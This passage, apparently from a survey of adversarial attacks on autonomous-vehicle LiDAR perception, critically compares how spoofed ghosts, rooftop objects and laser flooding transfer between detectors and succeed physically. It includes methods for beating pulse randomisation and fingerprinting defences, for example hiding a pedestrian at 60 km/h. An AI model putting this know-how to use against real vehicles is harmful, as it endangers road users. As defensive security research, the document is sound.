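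FusionRipper weakens the argument that fusion makes spoofing harmless, but it does little to make FLAT practical. Its successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average. A drift of 0.9 m in that time, enough to leave a local road, averages 3 cm per second, or 1.5 mm per sweep. The error grows faster towards the end, but even at 1 m/s it would change by only 5 cm per sweep. An attacker with that much control could already steer the car off the road, and would have little reason to distort its view of other vehicles.

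An attacker can also corrupt the pose through the LiDAR itself. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a laser-spoofing attack on SLAM, software that maps a car's surroundings and locates the car within them at the same time. *Drift with Devil*, by contrast, treats LiDAR positioning as the trustworthy source for correcting satellite positioning. IMU-based compensation would be largely immune to the attack on SLAM too.

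Shen and colleagues suggest addressing the larger problem of a car leaving its lane by comparing the car's estimated position with the lane markings a camera detects. At the time, Apollo used its lane detection only to calibrate the camera, and Autoware did not use lane detection at all. The check would need to allow for deliberate lane changes and worn markings, and an attacker can also fool lane detection.

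## Whether an attack made for one detector works on another

An attacker rarely knows which detector a passing car runs, because few companies publish their perception software. An object or a pattern of false points optimised against one model therefore has to work on a different one. The two models may differ in random seed, design or training data, and the car will also meet scenes that the attacker never recorded. Few experiments change only one of these factors at a time.

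### A new scene or a new training run

How well an attack works in new scenes depends largely on how its makers optimised it. Tu and colleagues optimised each rooftop mesh over thousands of cars, so their success rates already include transfer between scenes. Adv-LiDAR tunes its false points to one point cloud at a time, and Sun and colleagues point out that these points may fail on another. An attacker can in principle reuse FLAT's pose errors on another sweep, but Li and colleagues give no success rate for this.

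To measure the effect of the training run, Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR twice from different random seeds and optimised a mesh against each copy. The mesh made for the first copy hid the car in 77.3% of cases on that copy, but only 53.9% on the second. The mesh made for the second copy hid the car in 72.1% of cases on that copy and 73.5% on the first. The first copy may be easier to fool, since both meshes did better on it.

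These figures give a rough baseline for comparing designs, since transfer between two copies of one network can be 20 points higher in one direction than in the other. The baseline is rough because the genetic search is random, so a second search against the same copy might have produced a different gap.

### Rooftop meshes on other designs

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for each combination of mesh and detector in the experiments by Tu and colleagues.

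| Mesh optimised against | On PointPillars | On PointRCNN | On PIXOR | On PIXOR with density voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 57.5 | 28.4 | 54.9 | 38.4 |
| PointRCNN | 20.5 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| PIXOR | 8.2 | 20.1 | 77.3 | 66.0 |
| PIXOR with density voxels | 7.7 | 20.0 | 66.4 | 80.9 |

The two versions of PIXOR share most of their weaknesses. Attacks transfer much better from PointPillars to PIXOR than in the other direction. A mesh made for PointPillars hides the car from PIXOR in 54.9% of cases, while one made for PIXOR hides it from PointPillars in 8.2%. This gap is much larger than the one between the two seeds. An attacker who didn't know the target would do best with the PointPillars mesh, which hides the car in at least 28.4% of cases for every detector tested.

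Some of the low rates may not reflect transfer at all. An attack counts as successful whenever a correct box drops below an IoU of 0.7, and any bulky object on the roof can push a borderline box below that threshold. An unaltered couch hid the car from PIXOR in 23.3% of cases, so the mesh made for PointRCNN, at 33.3%, did only ten percentage points better. There is no such baseline for PointPillars, so any bulky object might achieve the 8.2% rate there.

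Tu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to point-level processing, which PointPillars and PointRCNN use and PIXOR does not, and which probably makes those two detectors more robust to rooftop objects. This explanation is plausible for the 8.2%. PIXOR's input is the same wherever a point lies within a 10 cm cell, so a search for an attack on PIXOR does not select for exact positions within cells. PointPillars receives those positions, and they are unlikely to fool it if they were not chosen to.

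PIXOR\*, the version of PIXOR that takes learned pillars as input, is more robust than PIXOR, but this only partly supports the idea that the input representation governs transfer, because the experiment measured direct attacks. If the idea is right, a mesh made to attack PIXOR should work poorly on PIXOR\*, and one made to attack PointPillars should work well. Nobody seems to have run that test, though it would take few resources.

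### Optimised ghosts and recorded ones

Sun and colleagues built 20 Adv-LiDAR patterns to fool Apollo 5.0, and all 20 failed on PointPillars and PointRCNN. With 20 trials, a true success rate of up to about 14% could still produce no successes, so the test rules out frequent transfer but not occasional transfer.

Adv-LiDAR's failure to transfer isn't surprising, because it adjusts its points using Apollo's own cell features and confidence scores, which the other two detectors don't have. The training data also differed. Sun and colleagues used Baidu's released Apollo model, which has its own labelling, and trained the other two on KITTI. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

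Patterns copied from half-hidden cars worked on all three detectors. This is not strictly transfer, because the patterns were not optimised against any particular detector and so could not have overfitted to one. Apollo's failure is the most informative, because Apollo's model has its own labels, so its weakness is unlikely to come from a quirk of KITTI.

### Distorted sweeps on a second detector

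Li and colleagues computed FLAT's pose errors with PointRCNN and then tested them on PointPillar++, a version of PointPillars that also receives a map of which space is visible to the sensor. Errors in both position and orientation reduced PointPillar++'s mAP on nuScenes from 35.4 to 14.8. It fell to 16.4 with orientation errors alone, 20.6 with position errors alone and 20.7 with the smooth cubic version of the attack. The errors targeted car detection, but AP fell more for pedestrians, from 66.9 to 18.6, than for cars, from 80.0 to 45.0.

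These results are not directly comparable with the drop in PointRCNN's AP to almost zero, because that AP was measured for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The nuScenes measure is an average over ten classes, and a box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

Under the looser rule, a box that merely followed the moved points should normally still count, because position errors of at most 10 cm along each axis cannot move a point by more than 17 cm. Yet AP for cars fell by 23.1 points at the 0.5 m limit and, calculating from the overall average, by about 22 points at the three wider limits. Misplaced boxes can explain very little of this fall, so PointPillar++ must have missed cars, given them lower confidence scores or reported cars that weren't there.

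It is much less clear whether anything transferred, because the PointPillar++ results include no test with random errors. On PointRCNN, random errors in position and orientation reproduced 88% of FLAT's effect. If PointPillar++ is about as sensitive to such errors, they would have caused most of its accuracy loss without any optimisation, perhaps because a badly corrected sweep is bad input for every detector.

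### Altered pedestrians and carried objects

The simulations in *OBJVANISH* include an unaltered pedestrian, which is a better baseline. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each detector found the pedestrian, averaged over the three CARLA scenes. Changes to topology and connectivity alter the structure of the pedestrian's 3D model.

| Detector | Unaltered | Topology changed | Connectivity changed | Intensity changed | With other objects |
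|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 90.7 | 50.4 | 81.0 | 73.0 | 34.9 |
| IA-SSD | 83.8 | 21.8 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 31.0 |
| SAFDNet | 94.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 86.9 | 30.0 |
| VoxelNeXt | 84.6 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 21.5 |
| HEDNet | 86.9 | 84.1 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 22.2 |
| PDV | 80.4 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 14.1 |

Adding objects works on all six detectors, but changing the topology badly affects only PointRCNN and IA-SSD, the two that work directly on points. The other four use voxels, alone or together with points, and lose at most seven percentage points. The topology change therefore appears to hide pedestrians if tested only on IA-SSD, but to have no effect if tested only on VoxelNeXt.

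Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger change in the pedestrian's point distribution. The scoring may exaggerate the effect, because a detection counts only if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. If a detector drew one box around a person and a large carton, and that box was twice the size of the true one, the detection would not count, although a car would presumably still brake.

Li and colleagues optimised their text prompts against PointRCNN alone, so the prompts' 87.7% average success rate across six detectors also reflects transfer. If that average comes from the same set of objects as the 94.6% on PointRCNN, the other five detectors average about 86%, so little is lost in transfer. But random prompts already achieved most of that success, at 71.0%.

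An alternative search that freely changed the prompt's numerical encoding, instead of choosing among words, averaged 78% and varied more between detectors. Limiting the attacker to ordinary words may have helped because it leaves fewer fine details to tune to PointRCNN, but this is tentative because the two ranges overlap.

### Old and new detectors under direct attack

In a July 2026 study, Chandorkar and colleagues tested whether newer detectors still have the weaknesses of older ones. They ran five attacks on PointPillars, CenterPoint, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. Three lower the detector's confidence by adding, shifting or deleting points. A fourth disrupts the network's intermediate features. These four need access to the model, while the fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box search. The table gives the relative loss of AP for cars on nuScenes, in per cent.

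| Detector | Input | Points added | Points shifted | Points deleted | Features disrupted | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars | 85.4 | 10.0 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 32.2 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 3.9 | 65.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 | −0.1 |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 7.8 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 0.3 |

Adding points harms the pillar detectors most, while shifting points harms the voxel detectors most. Whether a detector uses pillars or voxels matters more than the age of its design. On Waymo's driving dataset, which was recorded with a 64-beam sensor instead of a 32-beam one, shifting points reduced average precision by 91.0% and 88.5% for the two voxel detectors, and by 18.6% and 9.4% for the two pillar detectors.

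CenterPoint and PillarNeSt share the same type of output stage, but their weaknesses differ along with their inputs, much as in the PIXOR\* experiment, although PillarNeSt also has a different, pre-trained backbone. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, weaknesses divide less clearly by input type. Added points reduced FocalFormer3D's AP on nuScenes by 31.8%, almost as much as the 36.5% that PointPillars lost.

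This is indirect evidence about transfer because the study has no table showing how attacks made on one detector perform on another. Two detectors can both be sensitive to shifted points but require different shifts. Chandorkar and colleagues chose the attacks so that at least one would suit each detector, expecting added points to disrupt pillar-based detectors and shifted points to disrupt voxel-based ones. The attacks also edit the point cloud directly, so the results concern the networks more than anything an attacker could build.

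In *LiDAttack*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe a genetic search that places a few points within 20 cm of the target. They report success rates of up to 90% on detectors that include PointPillars. In the 2026 study, however, the same attack left PointPillars' AP for cars unchanged. The two studies used different measures, success on chosen targets and AP over a whole dataset, and may also have used different settings.

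Chandorkar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models are robust to black-box attacks and that a universal noise pattern cannot easily fool them. LiDAttack uses the detector's scores to adapt its points to the target, so it isn't a universal pattern. The half-hidden cars that Sun and colleagues copied from KITTI fooled every detector in their study and required no access to a model.

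### The same ghosts for nine detectors

*ATLAS* (June 2026) applies unoptimised attacks to a much wider set of detectors. It alters Waymo's 195 validation drives, each about 20 seconds long, in twelve ways, which gives more than 460,000 point clouds. The attacks switch on and off every 32 sweeps, or 3.2 seconds.

Six of the versions use recorded points from a real car to add a ghost car 15 to 20 m ahead of the car carrying the LiDAR. Each adds 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points, and the ghost either keeps its position relative to that car or stays fixed on the road. The simulation places the added points along real beam directions and removes any points they would block. The other six versions delete 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle.

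The table gives success rates in per cent for ghosts of 500–1,000 points fixed on the road and for the 60-degree removal, which deletes 90% of the points. The mAP is for unaltered data.

| Detector | Sweeps used | mAP | Ghost reported | Vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32 | 77 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37 | 68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33 | 74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34 | 73 |
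| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37 | 71 |
| CenterPoint | 4 | 69.1 | 45 | 59 |
| MSF | 4 | 74.7 | 46 | 53 |
| MSF | 8 | 74.4 | 54 | 54 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50 | 50 |

Both attacks work some of the time on every detector, including the one that also uses a camera. With only 100–200 points, the ghosts succeed in 7% to 23% of cases. The 20-degree removal hides the vehicle in 94% to 100% of cases, because it deletes every point in the sector and leaves little for any detector to work with.

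The ghost rates are lower than the 80% that Sun and colleagues reached with far fewer points, but the ghosts in *ATLAS* stand farther away and the scoring is strict, so the lower rates don't show that detectors have improved. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the ghost's intended box with an IoU of at least 0.7. A ghost half a metre out of place may not count, though a car would probably brake for it.

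*ATLAS* reports as its main finding that detectors that score better on ordinary data miss fewer objects under removal attacks but detect more ghosts. The number of sweeps a detector uses fits the results better than its accuracy does. DSVT is nearly as accurate as PTT but behaves like the other single-sweep detectors. Giving CenterPoint four sweeps instead of one raises its ghost rate from 32% to 45% and lowers its removal rate from 77% to 59%, while its mAP rises by only 3.4 points.

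The scoring rule could also produce part of the trade-off. A detector that draws more accurate boxes will more often reach an IoU of 0.7, both on a ghost, which counts as a success for the attacker, and on the remaining points of a real car, which counts as a failure. This would happen even if a less accurate detector reported both objects just as often. Repeating the analysis at a lower IoU threshold would show how much of the effect remains.

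The detectors that use several sweeps still depend mostly on the current one. In the 40-degree removal test, the four-sweep CenterPoint missed the vehicle in about 47% of cases when only the current sweep was altered and in about 90% when all four were. Once the current sweep was clean again but the three earlier ones were still altered, the rate dropped to about 15%.

The researchers suspect that such different designs share the weakness because of a common training practice, ground-truth sampling, which pastes the points of labelled cars from one scene into another to give the network more examples. The pasted cars can break the rules of occlusion, much as injected ghosts do, and the network learns to detect them anyway.

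The evidence that ground-truth sampling, which pastes extra cars into training scenes, makes detectors accept ghosts is thin, although the abstract claims to trace the weakness to this practice. The researchers added a memory module to PHiM that compares each sweep with a prediction of what it should contain. Trained on a twentieth of the Waymo data, the new version resisted removal slightly better but accepted ghosts more often in five of six settings, by about 2.4 percentage points on average over all six. The researchers consider accumulated errors an unlikely cause and so favour ground-truth sampling. But the module also raised mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, and a detector that finds more real cars may well find more fake copies of them too. Training one detector with and without the pasted cars would test the explanation directly.

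### Similar features or a shared blind spot

One explanation of transfer is that networks with similar inputs learn similar features, so a perturbation that disrupts those features in one network also disrupts them in another. This fits the strong transfer between the two versions of PIXOR, the failure of Adv-LiDAR's patterns outside Apollo, and the fact that topology changes affect point-based detectors but not others.

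Similarity between detectors cannot fully explain transfer, because transfer often differs by direction. A mesh made for PointPillars succeeds against PIXOR in 54.9% of cases, but a mesh made for PIXOR succeeds against PointPillars in only 8.2%. The target's own weakness must also matter. PIXOR misses many cars with ordinary furniture on their roofs, so a mesh can hide a car from it without exploiting anything specific to PIXOR.

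The other explanation is that detectors all neglect physical constraints. They detect a car even when most laser beams pass straight through it, so an attacker can use the same points against all of them. This explains the ghosts well, since they work without optimisation on designs from 2018 to 2026. CARLO also supports this explanation, because its single check of where the beams went rejected most ghosts for all three detectors that Sun and colleagues tested.

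A failure to learn the rules of occlusion cannot explain why detectors miss cars carrying couches, umbrellas or rooftop meshes. The LiDAR points from these objects obey those rules, so a detector that applied them perfectly could still miss the car underneath. A gap in the training data is a more likely explanation. Tu and colleagues trained their detectors on KITTI, where roof cargo is rare, and the six detectors in *OBJVANISH* also started from KITTI. These experiments therefore compare different network designs with nearly the same source of training data.

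An attack that works on one detector can fail on another of the same design that was trained on different data. Kobayashi and colleagues' false shadow fooled PointPillars trained on KITTI but failed when PointPillars was trained on nuScenes. Carmakers train on their own recordings, so the published transfer rates for rooftop and carried objects may be too high for a commercial car whose training data includes plenty of cargo and luggage. Ghosts copied from half-hidden cars probably depend less on the dataset, because every detector for city traffic has to recognise a car when only a corner is visible.

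## The gap between simulated and physical attacks

Most success rates reported in the papers from 2019 to 2021 come from computed point clouds. The table shows what the researchers computed and what they did with real equipment.

| Attack | Computed | Done with hardware | Highest grade of hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv, 2019 | Success across poses and labels | Drove past one printed object | Moving vehicle |
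| Adv-LiDAR, 2019 (Cao and colleagues) | Final positions of the false points, and the ghost vehicle | Recorded false points on a VLP-16 | Bench |
| Rooftop mesh, 2020 | Everything | Nothing | None |
| Ghosts from half-hidden cars, 2020 (Sun and colleagues) | Adding the patterns to road scenes | Recorded up to 200 false points and reproduced two patterns | Bench |
| Placed objects, 2021 | Success in 200 KITTI frames | Drove towards a car with two drones hovering near it | Moving vehicle |
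| Object removal attack, 2021 | Everything, within laser limits from earlier bench tests | Nothing | None |
| FLAT, 2021 | Everything | Nothing | None |

Physical tests of laser attacks have covered a narrow range of conditions, mostly with stationary targets. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier laser studies with physical tests. Only three of them attacked a moving target, all at 5 km/h or less and from no more than 15 m away.

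A simulation can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. Later tests suggest that early simulations overestimated the effect of shaped objects and underestimated the effect of lasers, at least on older sensors.

### Beams that miss the shape

As a car approaches an optimised shape, its LiDAR beams hit different parts of it. A beam that hits an object 15 m away, half a metre below the sensor, will hit it 3.3 cm higher up once the car has moved a metre closer. On a flat, upright surface this doesn't change the measured shape, but on the side of a spike it moves the measured point forwards or backwards.

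Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AE-Morpher*, consider this the main reason adversarial objects lose their effect in practice. To check this, they moved a LiDAR back and forth in front of a figurine and then a box. The figurine's point cloud changed a lot, while the box's hardly changed.

To measure the loss, they made 200 ornaments for each of two detectors, largely following Tu and colleagues' method. Every ornament hid a car 15 m away when rendered digitally. They then put the ornaments on a car in the SVL Simulator, a more realistic driving simulation, and repeated the test with rebuilt versions. The table gives the percentage that still hid the car.

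| Detector and ornament | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, original | 46.5 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 34.5 |
| PointPillars, rebuilt | 51.5 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 41.0 |
| PointRCNN, original | 38.5 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 44.5 |
| PointRCNN, rebuilt | 41.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 50.5 |

About half of the original ornaments failed at the distance they were made for, even though both tests were simulations. Rebuilding them helped a lot at 14 and 15 m but much less at 10 and 16 m. The rebuilt ornaments' success rate against PointPillars fell from 84% at the design distance to 41% one metre beyond it, so they still depend heavily on where the beams land.

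### Rebuilding the object from flat strips

AE-Morpher keeps the existing optimisation and modifies the object it produces. It first identifies which vertices to preserve. It renders the object at several distances, shifting it slightly each time, and finds the smallest set of points that still fools the detector at each distance. It selects the vertices that produce these points and combines them across all distances.

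Each of these vertices then becomes a flat patch facing the sensor, so a beam that lands slightly too high or too low still returns nearly the right distance. In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues extended the vertices only vertically, because LiDAR points are much closer together horizontally. They joined these vertical edges side by side to form a folded strip, like a paper screen. They then stacked one strip for each row of vertices and added some thickness at the back, out of the LiDAR's view.

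The rebuilt ornaments are also easier to make. The original mesh's surface passed through itself in many places, and a commercial checking program rejected the mesh as unprintable. The rebuilt mesh had no such intersections and passed the check. Seen from behind, five rebuilt ornaments averaged 0.9 m² in area, compared with 2.8 m² for the originals, which were about as large as the back of a car and much larger than Tu and colleagues' mesh could be.

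Zhu and colleagues also drove a simulated car towards these five ornaments while Apollo 7.0 processed its LiDAR data. When the car started 10 m away, the share of frames in which Apollo missed the target rose from 59% with the originals to 98% with the rebuilt versions. The share rose from 66% to 88% when the car started at 15 m, and from 71% to 86% at 20 m. The abstract gives an average improvement of 38.64%, but that figure is for the 10 m approach only. The five ornaments may also be more effective than typical, since only about half of the 200 rebuilt ornaments worked against PointPillars at 10 m in the stationary test.

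### From the simulator to cardboard

For the hardware test, Zhu and colleagues cut a rebuilt ornament out of cardboard and put it on the roof of a real car at night. They moved a 16-beam LiDAR slowly towards the car from 12 m away and ran PointPillars on the recording. The attack succeeded 71.4% of the time. The detector found the car consistently when plain cardboard was on the roof instead. In a second test, in daylight and with the ornament on the boot lid of another car, the attack succeeded 80.8% of the time between 12 and 3 m.

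These rates are 7 to 27 percentage points below the simulated averages for approaches from 10 and 15 m. Zhu and colleagues suggest three causes: they could not attach the ornament in the best position, the real surroundings were busier, and the simulated LiDAR had 64 beams while the real one had 16. Their evidence for busier surroundings is doubtful. They compare about 450,000 real points with 7,000 simulated ones, but a 16-beam sensor that measures every 0.2 degrees returns at most 28,800 points per sweep.

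The change of sensor probably matters more. If the beams are 2 degrees apart, as on the VLP-16, they are 42 cm apart at 12 m. Each layer of the night-time ornament was about 14 cm high, so a given layer has about a one in three chance of being hit by a beam. The detector can hardly have received the intended pattern at that distance, and a car scanned so coarsely is easier to miss even without the ornament.

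The plain cardboard is a useful control because it shows that the car could still be detected with something on its roof. But Zhu and colleagues did not build an original ornament, so the benefit of rebuilding one has been shown only in simulation. They also tested only two cars, both from behind.

Smoothing the point cloud before detection reduced the rebuilt ornaments' success rate in simulation from 84% to 22.5%. It also lowered average precision on KITTI from 86.6% to 80.8% for cars and from 81.9% to 62.9% for cyclists, which is a large loss of accuracy for protection against a rare attack. Adding a second LiDAR with its own detector reduced the success rate by at most 10.4 percentage points.

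### A plain sphere as the control

Cheng and colleagues wanted to make results for adversarial objects comparable. Their protocol treats the starting shape, its position, the loss and the limits on the mesh as separate parts that a researcher can swap. It uses one set of KITTI scenes to make an object and another to test it, then moves the object into the CARLA simulator. Their attack success rate is

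(*p₀* − *pₐ*) / *p₀*

where *p₀* is the detector's average precision before the attack and *pₐ* its precision afterwards. A fall from 80% to 60% counts as a success rate of 25%. Tu and colleagues' rates, which count individual hidden cars, are not comparable.

The table gives these rates as percentages for 3D boxes. The "new loss" lowers each box's confidence in proportion to its IoU, and in two-stage detectors it targets the second stage. PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN are two-stage detectors that use voxels, and PV-RCNN also uses individual points.

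| Detector | KITTI, sphere | KITTI, Tu's method | KITTI, new loss | CARLA, sphere | CARLA, Tu's method | CARLA, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3 | 22.4 | 35.2 | 48.3 | 50.8 | 56.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 38.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 | 21.5 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| SECOND | 9.6 | 12.7 | 17.5 | 47.0 | 41.3 | 46.1 |

The rates rise in the simulator, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that their meshes transfer well. But on three of these four detectors a plain sphere does at least as well as the optimised mesh, so the effect that transfers is mostly that of having something on the roof. SECOND loses almost five times as much precision to a sphere in CARLA as on KITTI, so the simulator seems to make these detectors more fragile, perhaps because they were trained on real recordings.

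Many of the failures are probably errors in the height of the box. On KITTI, a sphere lowers PointPillars' precision by 26.3% when boxes are compared in 3D, but by only 7.1% when they are compared from above. If a detector includes the object in the box, a car 1.5 m high can become 2.2 m high. This gives a 3D IoU of 0.68 and counts as a miss, even though the detector still puts the car in the right place on the road. For the optimised mesh, the drops are 44.0% in 3D and 23.3% from above, so optimisation also causes errors other than a wrong height.

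Cheng and colleagues ran PointPillars in four simulated CARLA traffic scenarios with and without random sensor noise, and found that the noise helped the attacker. With noise, average precision fell from 0.34 to 0.22 for the optimised mesh and from 0.51 to 0.36 for the sphere, but rose from 0.59 to 0.66 for an unaltered car. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. If that figure is in metres, it is several times what a typical car LiDAR produces, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a road.

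For its small test with a printed object and a real LiDAR, the paper shows a single scene in which the attack worked. It doesn't report a comparison with a printed sphere, which would have been the most important one given the CARLA results.

### Materials, missing points and weather

Simulations usually record a point for every beam that hits an object. Real surfaces may return too little light for the sensor to detect, especially if they are dark, or deflect it away from the sensor as a mirror does. The missing points could remove details an attack depends on, but they could also make the car harder to detect, so simulation could either overestimate or underestimate the attack's success.

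The effect of reflected intensity is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues left it out, but changing it alone hid some pedestrians in the *OBJVANISH* simulations. An attacker who chose the material deliberately might therefore do better than a simulation of shape alone predicts, and one who used whatever material the printer takes might do worse.

Printing errors should mostly weaken the attack. Tsai and colleagues tested printed objects only with a 3D scanner, and no one seems to have measured the effect of these errors with a vehicle's LiDAR.

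There also seem to be no measurements of these attacks in rain, fog or snow. Water in the air scatters laser light, which weakens distant returns and can add false points nearby. Scattering would weaken an attacker's laser, but also the true echo that the laser has to overpower. Zhu and colleagues argue that weather affects LiDAR less than it affects cameras. Their night and daytime tests suggest that darkness matters little for a shaped object, but those tests don't cover rain.

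### Lasers stronger than the models assumed

Adv-LiDAR and the attack with half-hidden cars both assume that a laser can reproduce a pattern of points chosen beforehand. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured this ability, which they call chosen-pattern injection, in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees on a VLP-16, compared with the 200 points within 10 degrees that Sun and colleagues had managed.

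Sato and colleagues found that neither daylight nor distances of up to 10 m made much difference to their attack. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao and colleagues had found that their laser became weaker outdoors and in daylight. Sato and colleagues suspect that the earlier beam was poorly focused, so the weakening may have been due to the equipment rather than a physical limit.

Control over individual points was good but not perfect. Within one sweep, each point's distance was off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by another 35 cm or so between sweeps. All of this error was along the beam, but the Frustum attack, another method of creating ghosts, had also added random sideways and vertical errors. According to Sato and colleagues, this greatly overestimated the real errors and made the attack look less successful than it should have.

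With 6,000 points, about three times as many as a nearby car returns, an attacker can copy the car directly, without exploiting any weakness in the detector. The attacker can replace nearly every beam that would otherwise pass through the ghost, so the premise behind CARLO and *Shadow-Catcher* no longer holds on this sensor. Sato and colleagues drew the same conclusion about such defences but did not test them.

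### Unpredictable pulses

Results from the VLP-16 generalized poorly to other sensors. Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven LiDARs, and only the VLP-16 allowed an attacker to place a chosen pattern. The VLP-32c, from the same maker, fires two lasers at once, so each false flash produces two points at the same distance.

Newer sensors vary the time between pulses, mainly to avoid interference from other LiDARs. An attacker who detects one pulse can no longer predict the next. If the firing time varies over a range of 100 nanoseconds, a point meant to appear at 6 m can land anywhere in a band 15 m deep. For five sensors with this feature, Sato and colleagues report that the resulting error has a standard deviation of 1.5 to 110 m. Applying their conversion formula to the timings they list gives about half those values (5 nanoseconds converts to 75 cm, for example, but they report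 1.5 m), so their simulations may overstate the protection.

In those simulations, the false car was up to 14 m ahead, and an attack counted as successful if any box the detector reported overlapped the false car at all. Without timing randomisation, the attack worked in at least 80% of cases on each of five detectors trained on KITTI. Timing randomisation reduced the average success rates to between 16% and 34%.

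The training data made an even larger difference. With randomisation, the average success rate against PointPillars was 10% for Apollo's version, 16% for the version trained on Waymo, 90% for the one trained on Lyft's dataset and 100% for the one trained on nuScenes. The last figure is suspicious because it didn't change even when points moved by as much as 191 m. A model that reports a box there with or without the false points would score the same, and Sato and colleagues give no rate for an empty road.

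Pulse fingerprinting, the other protection, lets a sensor recognise its own light. The Hesai XT32 appears to send two pulses for each measurement, with a varying gap between them, and to accept only echoes with the right gap. Random flashes sometimes matched the gap by chance, producing 113 false points, or 2.1% of the measurements under attack.

This protects much better against removing real cars than against injecting false ones. In simulation, keeping only 100 random points of a false car reduced the injection success rate by just 3% on average, since detectors can infer a car from a few points. Assuming 100 points is generous to the attacker, because the 113 points in the physical attack were spread over at least 34 degrees, which would leave about 50 on a car 15 degrees wide. The conclusion probably still holds, as injection success fell substantially only when around ten points were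 left. Removing 100 random points from a real car, by contrast, leaves most of it visible, and the average success rate for removal was 63% lower than on the VLP-16.

### Removing points without timing them

Unpredictable timing also defeats the removal attack in *You Can't See Me*, because that attack has to place a false return just in front of the sensor. Sato and colleagues therefore tried flooding the sensor with pulses faster than it fires its own, so that a false pulse arrives during almost every measurement regardless of the sensor's timing. The attacker cannot control where the points appear, but moving them from their true positions to random distances is enough to hide an object.

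On the VLP-16, flooding removed more than 5,300 points, compared with about 6,600 for the timed attack. Flooding also worked on three of the four tested sensors that had only timing randomisation. The fourth, an Ouster OS1-32, lost only 28 points because it uses a different wavelength from the attack laser. This difference would not protect it from an attacker with a laser of the same wavelength. In a physical test, flooding hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

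In their 2025 study, Sato and colleagues adapted the attack to sensors with fingerprinting. If the sensor tolerates an error of *T* in the gap between two pulses and the attacker's pulses are *A* apart, the expected share of successful false returns is

min(1, *T* / *A*)

About a tenth of the false returns pass the check when the pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance. Firing faster raises that share, but it overheats the laser and weakens its light. The adapted attack therefore fires quickly only while the sensor is scanning the target and lets the laser cool between scans.

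In bench tests, this attack removed 96% to 100% of points in a region 20 degrees wide on two fingerprinting LiDARs, while ordinary flooding removed at most about 20%. Widening the region to 60 degrees reduced the figure to 38% on the XT32. Outdoors, with a parked car 12 m from the XT32, Apollo's detector missed the car 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The attacker needs to know roughly when the sensor scans the target, so the attack loses part of flooding's main advantage.

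### A laser and a car at 60 km/h

Keeping a laser on a moving sensor is difficult because an aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 m off target at 100 m. An ordinary camera could locate the sensor from 5 m but not from 10 m, so Sato and colleagues tracked the infrared light that every LiDAR emits. They also used a wider beam. The full system removed 97% of a pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 m, while the attack with a single narrower beam removed 61%.

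The tests took place on a private road, with a pedestrian standing near the lane and a car approaching from about 100 m away. The table shows how often, in per cent, the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. The columns without an attack are derived from the paper's detection rates, and the others are its attack success rates. The Livox Horizon, which has timing randomisation, was tested against ordinary flooding, while the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, was tested against the adapted attack.

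| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The result for the Horizon is strong because the detector nearly always found the pedestrian between 10 and 60 m when there was no attack. Higher speed did not make the attack less effective. The evidence for the AT128 is good only beyond 30 m. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, and closer than 10 m it did better under attack. Sato and colleagues explain the weaker results at short range by their receiver sometimes missing the LiDAR's pulses, but they do not discuss the detector's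 misses when there was no attack.

Motion weakened injection attacks more clearly. In a bench test, a VLP-32c recorded 9,711 false points over 73 degrees. When the attackers projected a ghost wall onto the road at 60 km/h, the same model recorded an average of at most about 1,000 over 10 degrees. Part of the difference may be deliberate, since a wall across one lane doesn't need to fill 73 degrees. The result also doesn't show that an attacker could inject the shape of a car, because false points on this sensor come in pairs at equal distances, which suits a flat wall.

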